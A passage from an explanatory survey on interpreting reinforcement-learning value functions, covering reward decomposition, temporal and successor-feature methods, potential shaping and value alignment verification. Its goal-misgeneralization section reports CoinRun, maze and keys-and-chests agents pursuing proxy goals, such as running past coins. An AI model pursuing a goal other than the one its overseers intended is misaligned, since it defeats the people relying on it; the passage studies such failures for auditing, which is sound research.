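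Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found problems with SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Two of its measures could get worse as an autoencoder trained, which would make an untrained one look better. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish them. On many of the others, a different design scored best in each set of runs. The most reliable test of concepts used probes on 113 datasets, up from 5 in the original version.

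These studies used language models and artificial data, so they don't show that the robot features are meaningless. The steering experiment is better evidence than a good description, because random features failed it.

### Why a feature must be altered before it is called a cause

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two ways of measuring how much each component of a reward model contributes to its score, using two models that score language-model answers. Like most critics, these models end in a weighted sum, with weights $\mathbf{w}$. The final activations are the sum of the embedded text and the outputs of 64 components, two in each of 32 layers, so multiplying a component's output by $\mathbf{w}$ gives its exact share of the score. This method, linear attribution, needs no further runs of the network. Nadaf measured a component's causal effect by activation patching, which replaces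 the component's activations for a good answer with those for a bad answer to the same prompt, then runs the rest of the network again.

Ranking components by attribution gave a different order from ranking them by patching effect, which suggests that attribution does not identify the components that matter most. The mean rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. For helpfulness in Skywork, the components with the largest attributions were in the last three layers, with a maximum of 5.60 in the last layer. Patching these components had almost no effect. The largest patching effect, 30.31, came from a component in the first layer.

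A component's attribution can differ from the effect of changing it. Suppose component A outputs 1 and has a weight of 0 in the final sum, while component B multiplies A's output by 5 and has a weight of 1. A's attribution is 0 and B's is 5, the whole score, but setting A to 0 reduces the score to 0. If a third component compensates for any change in B, then B has a large attribution, but changing it has no effect on the score.

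The correlations come from only one pair of answers for each of three qualities per model, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Patching activations in the first layer is almost like replacing the text, so a large effect there doesn't mean that the first layer evaluates helpfulness. Patching can also produce activations that never occur in normal use. If removing a direction has no effect, the network may still have the same information elsewhere, just as the CoinRun agent had other ways to detect buzzsaws. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the network needs the information.

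To test whether a critic's value depends on a diver feature, an inspector could raise and lower the feature within the range seen in normal play, run the remaining layers, and record the value each time. As a control, the inspector would change random directions by the same amount. In the two-neuron critic above, adding the diver direction would not change the value, even though the probe decodes the feature perfectly.

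## Building value functions that are easier to read

All the methods so far try to work out what a finished network's estimates depend on. A designer can instead change what the network learns, so it outputs each estimate in parts that a person can read. The parts can stand for kinds of reward, future time steps, or events such as picking up a diver. Some designers also replace the end of the network with a simpler formula, closer to the linear value functions that people could read directly.

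### One value for each kind of reward

Many reward functions are already sums. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of the video game Dota 2, where an agent's reward combined more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. Ordinary training adds these up and gives the agent only the total. Reward decomposition keeps the kinds of reward separate and trains one Q-function for each kind $c$:

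$$Q^\pi_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_{c,t} + \gamma r_{c,t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{c,t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s, a_t = a\,]$$

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the parts add up to the usual value:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

This is exact if every part describes the same policy $\pi$.

Suppose a version of Seaquest rewards the agent for shooting enemies and rescuing divers, and penalises it for losing the submarine. The agent has to choose between surfacing and firing:

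| Kind of reward | Surface | Fire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies shot | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Divers rescued | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Submarine lost | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | +2 |

An ordinary Q-network would output only the totals, 5 and 3. The last column shows that surfacing gives up some reward from enemies but reduces the risk to the submarine. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this list of differences a reward difference explanation. To shorten a long list, they look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Here the submarine's +4 outweighs the −3 on its own, so the agent would surface even if the divers made no difference.

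### Why all the parts need the same policy

An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trained each part by ordinary Q-learning, with the target $r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$. Each part estimates what an agent would collect if it pursued only that kind of reward. An agent can't follow the policies for all the parts at once, so the sum of their estimates is usually too high.

Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the result in a grid with gold bars worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ends the episode. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until the episode ended. Waiting one step reduced the treasure's value by only 1%, since the discount was 0.99. The gold value was calculated as if the agent would go back for the gold. Taking the treasure would have removed that value, so walking into the wall always had the higher total. The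 researchers found the cause by looking at the separate values.

Their own method picks one next action for all the parts, the one with the highest total:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

Each part then trains toward $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a^+)$. With a table of values and enough exploration, the total and every part provably converge to the correct values for the best policy, but the proof doesn't cover deep networks. In the grid, where the true parts could be calculated, the learned parts ended with almost no error, while HRA's parts remained far from the true values.

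The parts also revealed problems in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket. To guide learning, its designers added bonuses and penalties for speed, angle and distance from the landing pad to the reward. These almost entirely determined the agent's choices, even near the ground, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most. In the HRA agent, some parts that covered only penalties had large positive values, although their true values cannot be above zero. The team traced this to small errors from the training algorithm that grew as the network learned from its own estimates. An inspector can spot such an error without a Monte Carlo reference, but only if the parts are separate.

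If an agent chooses the action whose parts have the highest sum, the differences between the actions' parts show exactly how much each part contributed to the choice. They don't show what on the screen made the network predict a lost submarine, but an inspector can investigate that by applying attribution to one part at a time. The parts can be inaccurate, but the inspector can check each one by running the policy and adding up that kind of reward separately.

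### What reward decomposition requires and costs

The designer must know the kinds of reward in advance, and they must add up to the total reward. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model rewrites the program that calculates the reward so that it is split into named components. An inspector can check the rewrite by running both versions on recorded steps and comparing the results. A single reward, such as the coin in CoinRun, can't be split this way.

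Decomposing the value function seems to reduce performance only slightly, if at all. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) applies decomposition to soft actor-critic, a method for continuous actions. With a technique for handling conflicts between the parts' training updates, the decomposed version matched or beat the original in every environment tested. A separate actor chooses the actions in such agents, so the parts explain the critic that trained the actor and only indirectly explain the actor's choices.

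Recent work uses separate values in larger systems, mainly to improve training. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains an image generator on three rewards and reports better results on all three when the critic has one output per reward instead of a single output. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) computes a value and an advantage for each part of a robot's reward. When the policy updates for two parts conflict, it removes the conflicting component from the lower-priority update. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) splits the value by goal, so one small network can handle goal sequences of any length. These results show that decomposition works in large networks, but they don't show that it helps people understand the agents better.

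The parts of a value function are harder to interpret if the network doesn't simply add them. In *Compositional Learning for Modular Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Networks* (2025), a critic for managing telecom networks first predicts named performance measures, and another network can then turn them into a Q-value. An engineer can read each prediction but can't tell how much it contributes to the Q-value.

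### Do the parts help people understand an agent?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people who had never taken an AI course and were not computer science majors. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game with six kinds of reward. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which of four objects the agent would attack and then saw its choice. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw a bar chart of the decomposed values, and one saw both the maps and the chart. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

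People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither ($p = 0.005$). The difference between everyone who saw the bars and everyone who didn't was also significant ($p = 0.012$), but the corresponding difference for saliency maps was not significant at the 0.05 level ($p = 0.086$).

The bars also revealed that the agent had learned large penalties for damaging friendly units, even for actions that attacked enemies. The training method, SARSA, had estimated the value of a policy that still explored at random and therefore sometimes attacked friendly units. The finished agent no longer explored, so the values described the wrong policy. Only eight participants noticed the unreasonable penalties, and all eight had seen the bars.

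The explanations did not clearly help people predict the agent's next action. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Participants' comments suggest that some tried to use all the information and lost track of what mattered. So decomposed values seem more useful for finding faults and describing an agent's priorities than for predicting single decisions. The study used one simple game, and 78% of the participants had experience with the genre.

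### One value for each future step

Kinds of reward don't show when the agent expects them. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to reach a chest worth 4. With a discount of 0.95, the expected discounted rewards are:

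| Direction | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The totals are close, but the drone gets its first reward three steps earlier if it goes down. The undiscounted rewards are equal, so it prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

The network learns such a list with one output for each of the next $N$ steps and a last one for all later rewards. The observed reward is the target for the first output. The other targets come from the network's list for the next state, discounted and shifted one place later, because a reward two steps away now is one step away from the next state. Training on the total alone did not produce the right list, since many lists have the same total.

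This method doesn't require named kinds of reward, and it can start from a trained agent. Towers and colleagues retrained DQN agents on three Atari games:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 387 | 399 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The small gains may come from the additional training. The retrained agents ran about 10% slower. They choose actions by the sum of the list, so its parts accurately reflect how they make decisions. But the original agent may have relied on different expectations, even though its total values were close to the retrained agent's.

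In Space Invaders, the list of expected rewards showed one every eight or nine steps, about as often as the agent can hit an alien. In one Seaquest frame, the agent expected an earlier reward from firing than from waiting, after which the two lists were nearly equal. The two Q-values alone would show that the agent expects to lose little by waiting, but not that this is because waiting only delays the reward. Each output can also cover several steps to extend the forecast. For example, six outputs of five steps each cover 30 steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) similarly explains an action by the outcomes expected at each future step.

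### Why a Q-function can't reveal the expected outcomes

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that information about what an agent expects to happen has to be stored during training because it can't be recovered from the finished Q-function. In their example, an agent can go up or down from the starting state, and neither move earns a reward. In both places it reaches, one action then earns 2 and the other earns 1. Without discounting, going up and going down are both worth 2, so someone who sees only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent expects to take.

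The formal result covers tasks with more than one best policy, but the problem is more general. A value of 2 could also come from a guaranteed reward of 2 or an even chance of 4 or nothing. Running the agent shows what happens next, but this may differ from the outcomes that shaped its estimates. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. It overestimated its chance of going over 21, so it stopped drawing cards too early. Simulated games would show the true chance of going over 21, but not the overestimate that led the agent to stop.

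Their remedy is to train a second table, the belief map $H$, alongside $Q$. For each state and action, it stores the expected discounted number of later visits to every state and action. Whenever training updates $Q$, it updates $H$ from the same experience:

$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1},a^+) - H(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and $a^+$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The Q-value is the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward.

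For the agent that always steps right in the corridor, the map for stepping right from cell 1 contains 1 visit to cell 1, 0.9 to cell 2 and 0.81 to cell 3. Only the step right from cell 3 earns a reward, so the value is $0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$, as before.

Yau and colleagues prove that if the Q-table and the belief map both start at zero, they agree after every update. Keeping the map takes extra memory and computation but doesn't affect the agent's choices, so its performance is unchanged. However, the guarantee fails for deep networks, which start from random weights. A separate network then outputs the map, which may not match the Q-network. An inspector can detect inconsistencies by multiplying the map by the rewards and comparing the result with the Q-value. Even if the two match, the map may be wrong, because different sets of visits can have the same value.

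The map also needs an entry for every state and action, or for groups of them. The team tested it on blackjack, on balancing a pole with the states sorted into 162 bins, and on Taxi, a small grid task with 500 states. For larger tasks, they suggest tracking visits to human concepts instead. In chess, the map could then show that the agent expects to pin a knight.

### Predicting events

A general value function predicts the discounted total of any chosen signal, called a cumulant, not just the reward. If the cumulant is 1 whenever the submarine picks up a diver and 0 otherwise, the function predicts how many divers the agent will pick up, counting later ones less. Each entry in Yau and colleagues' belief map is a prediction of this kind, with visits to one state-action pair as the cumulant.

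Successor features connect such predictions to the value. The designer chooses event features $\phi(s,a)$ that determine the reward through fixed weights, $r = \mathbf{w} \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The network predicts their discounted totals under the policy, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, and the value is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose an enemy is worth 1 and a rescued diver 5. If the agent expects a discounted total of three enemies and 0.4 divers, the value is $3 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 5 = 5$. If the designer raises the reward for a diver to 10, the value of the same policy becomes 7 without any retraining, although a different policy may now be better. The parts faithfully explain the agent's choices if it chooses actions by this sum. However, the designer has to know which events determine the reward.

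*Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar weighted sum, but instead of using chosen events, its network learns a set of basic value functions and the weights that combine them for each goal. The parts still add up exactly, but they aren't labeled, so an inspector has to work out what each one represents, as with hidden neurons.

In *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023) use a network that learns which signals to predict, but they tie each signal to an object. The network's slot attention module divides the image into a few slots, ideally with one object in each. The network then learns one signal per slot and predicts that signal's future total. The team tested this in a grid where the agent collects a red object and then a blue one. To map each prediction, they placed the agent at every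 position and coloured that position by the predicted value. One map was brightest near the red object and another near the blue one.

These maps are easy to read, but they only partly explain the decision. The network combines the predictions with ordinary hidden features, so the value may depend on those features instead. The learned signals also have no defined meaning, so a map that is bright near the red object doesn't show what the network is predicting there. An ordinary Double DQN agent learned the grid task slightly faster than the new agent when the objects stayed in the same place, but more slowly when they moved after every episode. The method depends on slot attention to separate the objects. Slot attention does this largely by colour, so objects of similar colour may share a slot.

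### Replacing the last layers with stored examples

Another approach keeps a single value but calculates it in a more readable way. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, built a Q-network that compares each state with a small set of learned reference points, called keys. Image filters first turn the screen into 256 numbers, $h(s)$. Each action has 20 keys, and each key $h_i^a$ has a fixed value $v_i$ between −25 and 25. The more similar the state is to a key, the more weight that key's value gets:

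$$w_i^a(s) = \frac{\exp(h(s) \cdot h_i^a)}{\sum_j \exp(h(s) \cdot h_j^a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i^a(s)\,v_i$$

If three keys have values of −10, 0 and 20 and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the Q-value is the weighted sum, 13. An inspector can see which keys produced the estimate. A second part of the network learns to reconstruct screens from $h(s)$, so it can also turn a key into an image of the situation that key represents.

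After 10 million frames, the agent scored higher than the team's Double DQN agent in all eight Atari games tested. In Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 6,132 compared with 2,251. The keys may not explain the gain, because the agent also explored differently. Training took about twice as long.

The weighted sum is exactly how the agent calculates its values, but the images of the keys explain only a small part of its behaviour. For Ms. Pac-Man, the images showed yellow blobs in many places, which suggested that the network had memorised positions of the player. To test the images, Annasamy and Sycara chose actions by comparing the screen with the reconstructed images instead of comparing $h(s)$ with the keys. This matched the agent's actual action at most 31% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine actions. Emphasising reconstruction more during training made the images clearer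 but lowered the Ms. Pac-Man score by about 45%.

The images did help Annasamy and Sycara design useful tests. When they put an extra pellet next to a route the agent had used in training, the agent followed its old route and left the pellet behind. When they turned a triangle of aliens upside down in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. They conclude that the network had learned shallow features that fit familiar situations, rather than how the objects interact.

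Pham and Cangelosi, in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, make an earlier part of the network readable instead. Their filters don't overlap, so the attention map lines up with the objects on the screen. They tested the network on 57 Atari games and report performance comparable to an ordinary network with attention. The map shows which parts of the screen the network attends to, but it doesn't divide the value among the objects.

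### Linear and quadratic value models

Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, return to a formula that people can read in full. They describe each state by 19 features and fit one of two models to the values of a DQN agent:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}(s) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{V}(s) = \mathbf{x}(s)^\top W\, \mathbf{x}(s)$$

The linear model has one weight per feature. The quadratic model has a weight for every pair of features, so it can represent cases where one feature matters only in combination with another. The program then uses the fitted model $\hat{V}$ to guide the agent's training, adding $\gamma \hat{V}(s') - \hat{V}(s)$ to each reward. This bonus encourages progress without changing which policy is best. The program repeats this cycle of training and fitting 20 times.

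The only test was Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger in a small grid and drives the passenger to a destination. Ordinary DQN learned the task in 8 of 10 runs, the linear version in all 10 and the quadratic version in 9. Ten runs of each are too few to show that the models made training more reliable. The quadratic version reached the highest reward threshold after an average of 660 training rounds, DQN after 718 and the linear version after 736.

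In the linear model, the largest weight was on having the passenger in the taxi, which makes sense as a step toward the goal. However, the DQN still chooses the actions, so the weights explain those choices only to the extent that the linear model agrees with the DQN, and a linear model can't capture some interactions that the DQN may use.

The weights are also ambiguous in the same way as those of the Go patterns. The 19 features represent five rows, five columns, five passenger locations and four destinations, and exactly one feature in each group is active at a time. Adding 1 to every row weight and subtracting 1 from every column weight would leave all the values unchanged. An inspector can therefore compare the weight for a passenger in the taxi with the weights for other passenger locations, but can't use the weights to decide whether the passenger's location matters more than the taxi's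 row.

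## What a value function does and does not reveal about an agent's aims

Even after measuring a critic's errors and tracing its estimates to particular features, an inspector may not know what the agent will pursue in a new situation. A high value for a state does not necessarily mean that the agent will try to reach it, because two agents can behave identically and have completely different value maps, and many agents choose their actions without using a value function at all.

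### One behaviour, many value maps

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning. Potential shaping is a kind of bonus that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The designer picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

VRAIL, the method with linear and quadratic value models, adds a bonus of this form. Over a whole run, nearly all the potentials cancel, because each one enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

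$$G' = G + [\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = G - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$$

As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the last term vanishes in a task that never ends, provided that the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. If episodes do end, the designer has to give the final states a potential of 0. Every return from a state $s$ then falls by $\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does next. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states what follows for any policy:

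$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad A'(s,a) = A(s,a)$$

Suppose an agent is in either a hall or a vault, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the hall, it can wait or enter the vault. In the vault, it can return to the hall or open a chest, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The designer gives the vault a potential of 8 and the hall a potential of 0. The table shows the values for an agent that acts optimally.

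| Action | Reward | Shaped reward | Q | Shaped Q | Advantage in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall: enter the vault | 0 | 7.2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Hall: wait | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| Vault: open the chest | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Vault: go back | 0 | −8 | 8.1 | 0.1 | −1.9 |

The agent enters the vault at once and opens the chest under both the original and the shaped reward, but the state values differ. With the original reward, the vault has a value of 10 and the hall 9. With the shaped reward, the vault has a value of 2 and the hall still has 9, so someone reading a map of these values would guess that the agent prefers the hall. The agent gains nothing by going in and out of the vault, because shaping adds 7.2 for entering and subtracts a discounted $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$ for leaving one step later. If the designer had instead used potentials of 9 for the hall and 10 for the vault,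 both states would have a value of 0, and the agent would still open the chest.

Adding a constant to every reward can change a value function without changing what the agent should do. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding $c$ is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of $c/(\gamma - 1)$. At a discount of 0.99, an extra reward of 1 per step therefore raises every value by 100 in an endless task. In a task that can end, the extra reward would give the agent an incentive to delay the ending.

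To learn what an agent prefers, an inspector should compare the advantages of actions in the same state, or their ranking, rather than the values of different states. Multiplying all rewards by 3 triples the advantages without changing the best behaviour, so their absolute sizes aren't comparable between agents. State values still matter when checking accuracy, since a critic trained on the original reward is wrong if it gives the vault a value of 2.

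These results apply to exact values. A deep network trained on a shaped reward may learn faster, slower or differently, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming that the equivalence carries over to nonlinear networks or to policies that depend on the absolute level of the values. The same ambiguity means that a reward can look wrong and still favour the right behaviour, which is one way agents trained on altered rewards, like some of Michaud and colleagues', can behave well.

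### Means and ends

Even without shaping, a high value doesn't show whether the agent is aiming for the state itself or for something the state leads to. In a game where keys open chests and only chests earn a reward, picking up a key raises the value because the agent may then open a chest. The value would also rise if the critic had been trained on a reward for both keys and chests.

An inspector who knows the game's rules can try to separate the two by turning the Bellman equation around:

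$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[V(s')]$$

If the key is only a means, the implied reward for picking it up is 0. In the vault example, the first set of values gives $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ for entering, and the second gives $9 - 0.9 \times 2 = 7.2$. Each result matches the reward that the critic learned from, but it would be wrong to conclude from the second that the agent would enter the vault and stop there. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore treats rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent, and trains a network to find the potential that makes the reward easiest to read. In the example, the easiest reward to read would plausibly be the original, which is nonzero for one action out of four.

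Changing the environment can show more directly whether an agent values something as a means or as an end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares levels with 3 keys and 10 chests to levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent that values keys for their own sake still opens chests when keys are scarce, but when keys are plentiful it takes long detours to collect keys it can't use.

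### An actor and a critic that learned different goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran such tests on PPO agents. Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward was for. They trained most agents on 100,000 random levels for 200 million steps, then changed one thing:

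| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze, first version | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze, second version | Goal is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
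| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The Keys and Chests agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory display. In CoinRun, an agent can score well without aiming for the coin, because an agent running right often hits it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent.

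The failure depended on the training levels. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the CoinRun critic had learned the same goal as the actor. They averaged its value estimates over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient maps highlighted the wall at the end at least as strongly as the coin. So the critic assigned high value to the place where the coin had always been. Attributions on ordinary levels, like those in the worked case above, could not have shown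 whether the high value came from the coin or from its usual location.

Up to this point, an inspector could have correctly predicted from the critic that the agent would ignore the coin. In the next test, the actor's behavior diverged from the critic's values. The team changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's value was highest just to the left of the wall, so an agent seeking the highest value would have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

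The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, so their errors about the coin differed even though they shared their convolutional layers. Langosco and colleagues conclude that actors and critics have different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to generalise differently from the same experience. They add that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values. The test shows that the critic can be a poor guide in situations where nobody has yet watched the agent, which is where an inspector most needs one. It covers only one game and a situation that never occurred in training, so it doesn't show how often actors and critics disagree.

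Behaviour can also reveal a goal without any value function. In a 20 by 20 grid, the same team compared how well an agent's path was explained by the agent heading for some particular square and by a simple rule that maps what the agent sees to an action. The probability of the first explanation was 0.9999 for an agent that walked reliably to where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for one that got lost when its starting point moved. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

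### Which agents consult their values

How much a value function says about an agent's future actions depends on what the agent uses to choose them.

| Agent | What chooses the action | Effect of altering the values after training |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest Q-value | The action changes once the order of the Q-values changes |
| Search | Values of the positions where the search stops, together with the rewards along the way | The choice can change, but less often if the search reaches the end of the game |
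| Actor-critic | The actor | None, unless training resumes |

Apart from any random exploration, a Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. An inspector who edits the screen and recomputes the Q-values therefore knows what the agent would do there, even if the values are inaccurate. The ranking of Q-values doesn't show why the agent prefers an action, but unlike the CoinRun critic, it can't conflict with the agent's behaviour.

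For a search agent, the inspector has to look at the value network together with the rewards that the search adds up. In the example, the shaped values are 9 for the hall and 2 for the vault. A program that looks one step ahead with the shaped rewards scores entering the vault at $7.2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 9$ and waiting at $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, so it enters. With the original rewards and the same value network, it scores entering at 1.8 and waiting at 8.1, so it waits forever. Chess programs avoid this complication because the only reward comes at the end of the game. Many search programs also use a policy network to decide which moves to examine, so the search may never reach a position with a high value.

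An actor-critic agent's critic is evidence about its training, because it helped determine which actions training made more likely. It would do so again if the agent kept learning after release. An audit of a frozen agent should use the critic to form hypotheses about what the agent might pursue, then test them on the actor. Editing a layer that the two share, as in the CoinRun experiment with buzzsaws, also tests the actor, but editing only the critic's output does not test behaviour. The actor may also contain value information of its own, as the probes of the Pong policy network suggested.

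### A driving test for values

Checking whether an agent's aims agree with a given standard can take far fewer questions than finding out what the aims are. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out how short such a test can be. They call an agent aligned to within $\varepsilon$ if, in every state, its policy's expected return under the human's reward function is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the best possible policy. Exact alignment means $\varepsilon$ is 0.

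The theory assumes that the human's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \phi(s)$, and that the robot acts perfectly according to its own weights $\mathbf{w}'$ on the same features. The tester first works out the human's best policy. For each state, the tester takes a best action $a$ and a worse action $b$ and computes the expected discounted feature totals after each, $\psi(s,a)$ and $\psi(s,b)$. The robot is certain to be aligned if its own weights prefer the best action every time:

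$$\mathbf{w}' \cdot [\psi(s,a) - \psi(s,b)] > 0$$

Many of these conditions are redundant. For example, a robot that would rather cross one patch of water than two will also prefer one to three. Removing the redundant conditions leaves a short test that works for any robot of this kind, without computing its policy.

In one of the paper's grids, the human's reward is 50 for a green goal cell, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue cell, which stands for water. Two comparisons between paths are enough to test the robot. The first checks that it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more white cells, and the second checks that it prefers white cells to blue ones. Suppose the first compares a path with the goal and 3 white cells to a path with 10 white cells and no goal. Ignoring discounting, the robot's reward weights must satisfy $w'_{\text{green}} - 7w'_{\text{white}} > 0$. A robot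 with weights of 5 for green and −1 for white passes with 12, although its values would look nothing like the human's. A robot with weights of 5 and 1, which make white cells slightly rewarding, fails with −2.

The number of questions depends on what the tester may ask. In the table, $k$ is the number of features and $d$ is the largest number of states that can follow an action.

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed for exact verification |
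|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most $k$ |
| Its values, V and Q | At most $k(d+1)$ |
| Its preference between two paths | A number that grows logarithmically, if the paths are random |
| Its action in chosen states | Exact verification is impossible |

The tester can use the robot's values to recover its reward, by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q as with the keys, and then solve for the weights. Actions alone aren't enough because a robot that is indifferent between two actions may give the right answer now and do something else later. In the extreme case, where the robot's reward is 0 everywhere, every action is optimal under that reward.

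Testers who can see only an agent's actions must rely on approximate tests. One option is to query the agent in "critical states", where the best action is much better than the average one. Brown and colleagues found that this method involved many redundant queries. Testing along a few informative paths took fewer queries and was nearly always accurate.

They also tested preferences between paths in a driving simulator. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only 6 of the 100 comparisons the human had answered. In a small pilot using real people's answers, accuracy was 72%.

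Two questions are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, according to a further theorem. But the result assumes that the tester can build any environment and that each "question" reveals the robot's entire best policy in the environment built for it.

### Where deep agents break the assumptions

Brown and colleagues note that the features can be as complex as one likes, including features learned by a deep network. It is harder to meet the requirement that the human's standard and the robot's aims depend on the same features. A deep critic's value is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer's outputs, but that doesn't make its reward a weighted sum of features that the tester knows.

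The test also needs the correct values for a robot that acts perfectly. A trained critic only estimates the values of an imperfect policy, and the critic's errors carry over into the reward the tester infers. Errors that vary between states could make the robot seem to have goals its training never rewarded.

Finally, the answers must come from whatever controls the robot. The CoinRun critic would rate stopping at the wall higher, but the actor would walk through it. A tester could still use the theory to choose informative situations for such an agent, but would have to watch what the actor does in them, which would provide evidence of alignment rather than proof.

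### The case for reading motives from values

A value function is most promising as evidence of an agent's aims when the agent uses it to judge plans. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of such agents, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a planning agent generally can't get the true reward for a plan it hasn't yet carried out, so it relies on its learned value function, even when the two disagree. For example, a person may never try an addictive drug because their learned values rate taking it as bad, although their brain's reward system would rate the drug highly. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the drug's reward. On this view, an inspector could predict the behaviour correctly from the value function but not from the reward function alone.

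*Human preferences as RL critic values* (Herd, 2023) makes the most optimistic version of the argument. If one part of a system determines how appealing each idea is, engineers could read that part and perhaps edit it. They might prompt the system to think about helping people, see which concepts become active, and raise the value attached to them. That would be much simpler than searching a whole network for goals. The values would be even more informative if the system had a separate one for each kind of reward.

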